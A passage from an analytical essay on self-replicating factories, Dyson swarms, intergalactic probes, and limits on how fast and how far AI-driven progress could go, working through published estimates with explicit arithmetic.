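*Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) is much less confident about the factories. It proposes that astronauts should direct them, or operators on Earth if the factories are on the Moon, and judges a fully independent self-copying factory to be beyond current technology. It suggests that perhaps only a civilization that already had a Dyson swarm could build one, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg use such factories to build the swarm. The two papers disagree mainly because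 they differ on whether automation will extend to every task.

### Probes to other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about six hours of the completed swarm's energy output could launch probes to every galaxy reachable at 80 percent of the speed of light. Each probe would weigh 15 tons, most of it fuel for slowing down. Its payload would be a 30-gram machine that could land on an asteroid, copy itself and build whatever else the mission required.

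They give no detailed design for this machine. They point out that an acorn weighing about a gram can grow into an oak, and they assume that engineers will eventually match anything nature does. Their upper limit is a 500-ton machine that Robert Freitas designed in 1980, which would need 500 years to copy itself. Launching that payload would take about 11,400 years of the swarm's entire output instead of six hours. The energy needed to reach other galaxies therefore depends more on how small a self-copying factory can be than on the Sun or rocket physics.

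The calculation does allow for failure in flight. A probe traveling at 99 percent of the speed of light can hit a speck of dust with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe survives impacts up to that strength and repairs any lesser damage. On the longest journeys, about one probe in 31 would then arrive, so they send 40 to each galaxy to guarantee that at least one does. Forty are too few for that. If the losses are independent, there is a 27 percent chance that all 40 are lost, and about 140 probes are needed for 99 percent confidence. (Most journeys are shorter, so the average risk is lower.)

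The extra probes would add little to the total resources needed. But they would not help if all the probes shared a weakness that nobody could test for in advance, such as a joint that slowly crumbles over a journey of billions of years.

### The parts a factory cannot make

All these plans rely on factories that can copy themselves. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a lunar factory that NASA studied in 1980 as evidence that later generations could build such factories. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from that study. The factory would have made only about 90 to 96 percent of its own components, a share known as closure. The rest would have come from Earth, including the hardest parts to make, such as chips, sensors and precision bearings.

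With 96 percent closure by mass, the factories' total output can't exceed 25 times the imports, and with 99 percent closure it can't exceed 100 times. The number of factories can double every month only if the imports do too, so in the long run the project grows no faster than the supply of its scarcest imported part. If a swarm used half of Mercury's mass and 1 percent came from Earth, the imports would total 1.7 × 10²¹ kg, more than the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. Thinner mirrors would reduce that amount enormously, as would importing only the chips, which weigh very little.

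Marinko explains why the last few percent are so difficult. A furnace needs a heat-resistant lining, and making that lining takes another furnace. Nearly all electrical insulation is plastic, which comes from oil and gas. On Earth, miners separate useful minerals from rock using gravity, water and air, which an asteroid mostly lacks. Marinko knows of no study that lists every input needed to turn raw rock into finished machine parts without supplies from Earth, even for a single metal.

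Some of these objections apply mainly to small probes. Mercury has more than a third of Earth's gravity, and a factory there could receive parts from Earth until it could make its own. Commenters on Marinko's article pointed out that some asteroids are rich in carbon compounds, and that a spinning machine can create artificial gravity. His concern about aging is harder to answer for probes, because the oldest working spacecraft are about 50 years old and a voyage to another star could take tens of thousands of years.

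Marinko accepts that self-copying machines are physically possible. A large number of AI engineers could quickly write the missing plan for them, perhaps in several competing versions. But the engineers would still have to build the furnaces and test which linings crack.

### Forty-four doublings

Going from present human energy use to the Sun's whole output takes about 44 doublings. The table shows how long this would take at several constant growth rates, with and without ten six-month pauses for engineers to test a new design.

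| Time per doubling | No pauses | Ten pauses of six months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years, as for robots recently | 265 years | 270 years |
| 1 year, as in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate | 44 years | 49 years |
| 1 month | 3.7 years | 8.7 years |
| 16 days, as in Binder's solar design | 1.9 years | 6.9 years |

Five years of testing hardly matters in the first row but makes up most of the time in the last two. A fixed delay matters more as everything else speeds up, so slow tests would hold back a very capable AI far more than they hold back people now. Even in the fastest row, growth takes nearly two years without pauses, and that estimate applies a design for open fields on Earth to 36 doublings that would have to happen in space.

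Builders could keep expanding with the old design while they tested the new one, but they would then have to replace the old machines or leave them without the improvement. Over a six-month test, the number of old machines would grow to about 1.4 times its starting level at one doubling a year, and to 64 times at one doubling a month. Builders could also skip the tests and accept more failures. That would be reasonable for cheap mirrors but dangerous for factories that copy themselves, because any defects would be copied too.

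Doubling times would probably also shorten with experience. Davidson and Hadshar guess that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the doubling time halved. Suppose the doubling time starts at a year, halves after every three doublings, and never falls below a month. The 44 doublings would then take about eight years instead of 44. The doubling time shortens four times in this calculation, and each reduction would require new machines that work. If each also required a six-month pause for testing, the total would rise to about ten years.

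### Ceilings on speed

Published estimates of how much AI could speed up progress range from about tenfold to a million-fold. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a century of technological progress in a decade and say this may well be an understatement. Forethought has put the theoretical limit on the pace of AI progress at about 100 times the recent rate. *AI 2027* presents its scenario as one of many possible futures. In that scenario, at least in a draft, the most advanced AI reportedly speeds up AI research a million-fold.

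The reasoning behind Amdahl's law implies that a job can go ten times as fast only if steps that cannot be shortened take up no more than a tenth of the original time. The limit is 1 percent for a hundredfold speedup and one part in a million for a millionfold speedup. A three-month training run would have to shrink to nine days for a tenfold speedup, 22 hours for a hundredfold one and eight seconds for a millionfold one, unless researchers found a way to do without it.

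The gap between ten and 100 arises partly because the figures refer to different kinds of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse mean progress in technology generally. They argue mainly that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while AI's total mental work is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. Once AI does about as much mental work as humanity, research effort would grow enormously. They expect the biggest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

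Amodei gives a similar estimate for biology, 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He doesn't predict faster progress because of the limits he lists, such as the speed of the physical world. Forethought's figure of 100 is for progress in AI itself, where many experiments need only a computer.

The gap between 100 and a million can't have the same explanation, since both figures concern AI research. A million-fold speedup leaves almost no time for experiments that must be run one after another, or for waiting for chips to produce results. The million-fold figure might describe how much thinking AI does per day. As a forecast of results, it would be right only if thought can replace nearly all experiments, or if AI can find much faster ones.

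Cotra's claim gives a date, so the speedup it implies depends on how long people would otherwise need to develop the technology. If they would need 200 years to develop a near-light-speed spacecraft, doing it in two requires everything, including construction and testing, to go 100 times as fast, or 1,000 times as fast if they would need 2,000 years. Epoch AI complains that almost nobody has tried to find out which number of years is closer.

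### Ceilings on level

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses effective compute to measure how far AI could eventually improve. Effective compute counts better software as though it were more computing power. The paper considers three sources of improvement.

| Source | Possible improvement |
|---|---|
| Software | about 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | about 10⁶ times |
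| Number of chips, using solar power on Earth | about 10⁵ times |
| Number of chips, using all the Sun's energy | a further 10⁹ times |

Multiplying these gives 10²³ with energy from Earth and 10³² with a Dyson swarm. Forethought presents these figures as rough estimates, and some are more reliable than others. Astronomers know the Sun's output well, but the chip figure combines a physical limit on the energy needed to erase a bit with a guess that one calculation erases about ten bits. Computers that avoid erasing information might exceed the chip figure.

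The software figure is the most speculative. Forethought estimates that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. Before GPT-6 existed, Forethought assumed that training it would take 10²⁹. If each operation is equally useful, software could become 100,000 times as efficient before it matched the brain. Forethought multiplies this by 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ to account for better data and methods that never evolved. This gives an estimated total gain of 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, with a midpoint of 10¹² on a logarithmic scale.

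MacAskill and Moorhouse report that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a given model about threefold each year. At that pace, software would reach this ceiling, a 10¹²-fold improvement, in 25 years. At 100 times the pace it would take three months, and at a million times, 13 minutes. A million-fold acceleration in results would therefore last only minutes, unless software has far more room to improve than Forethought thinks.

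The number of chips would take much longer to reach its limit. The last nine of the 32 factors of ten come from capturing the Sun's energy, so even an AI that perfected its software in an afternoon would have to wait for the mines and factories on Mercury.
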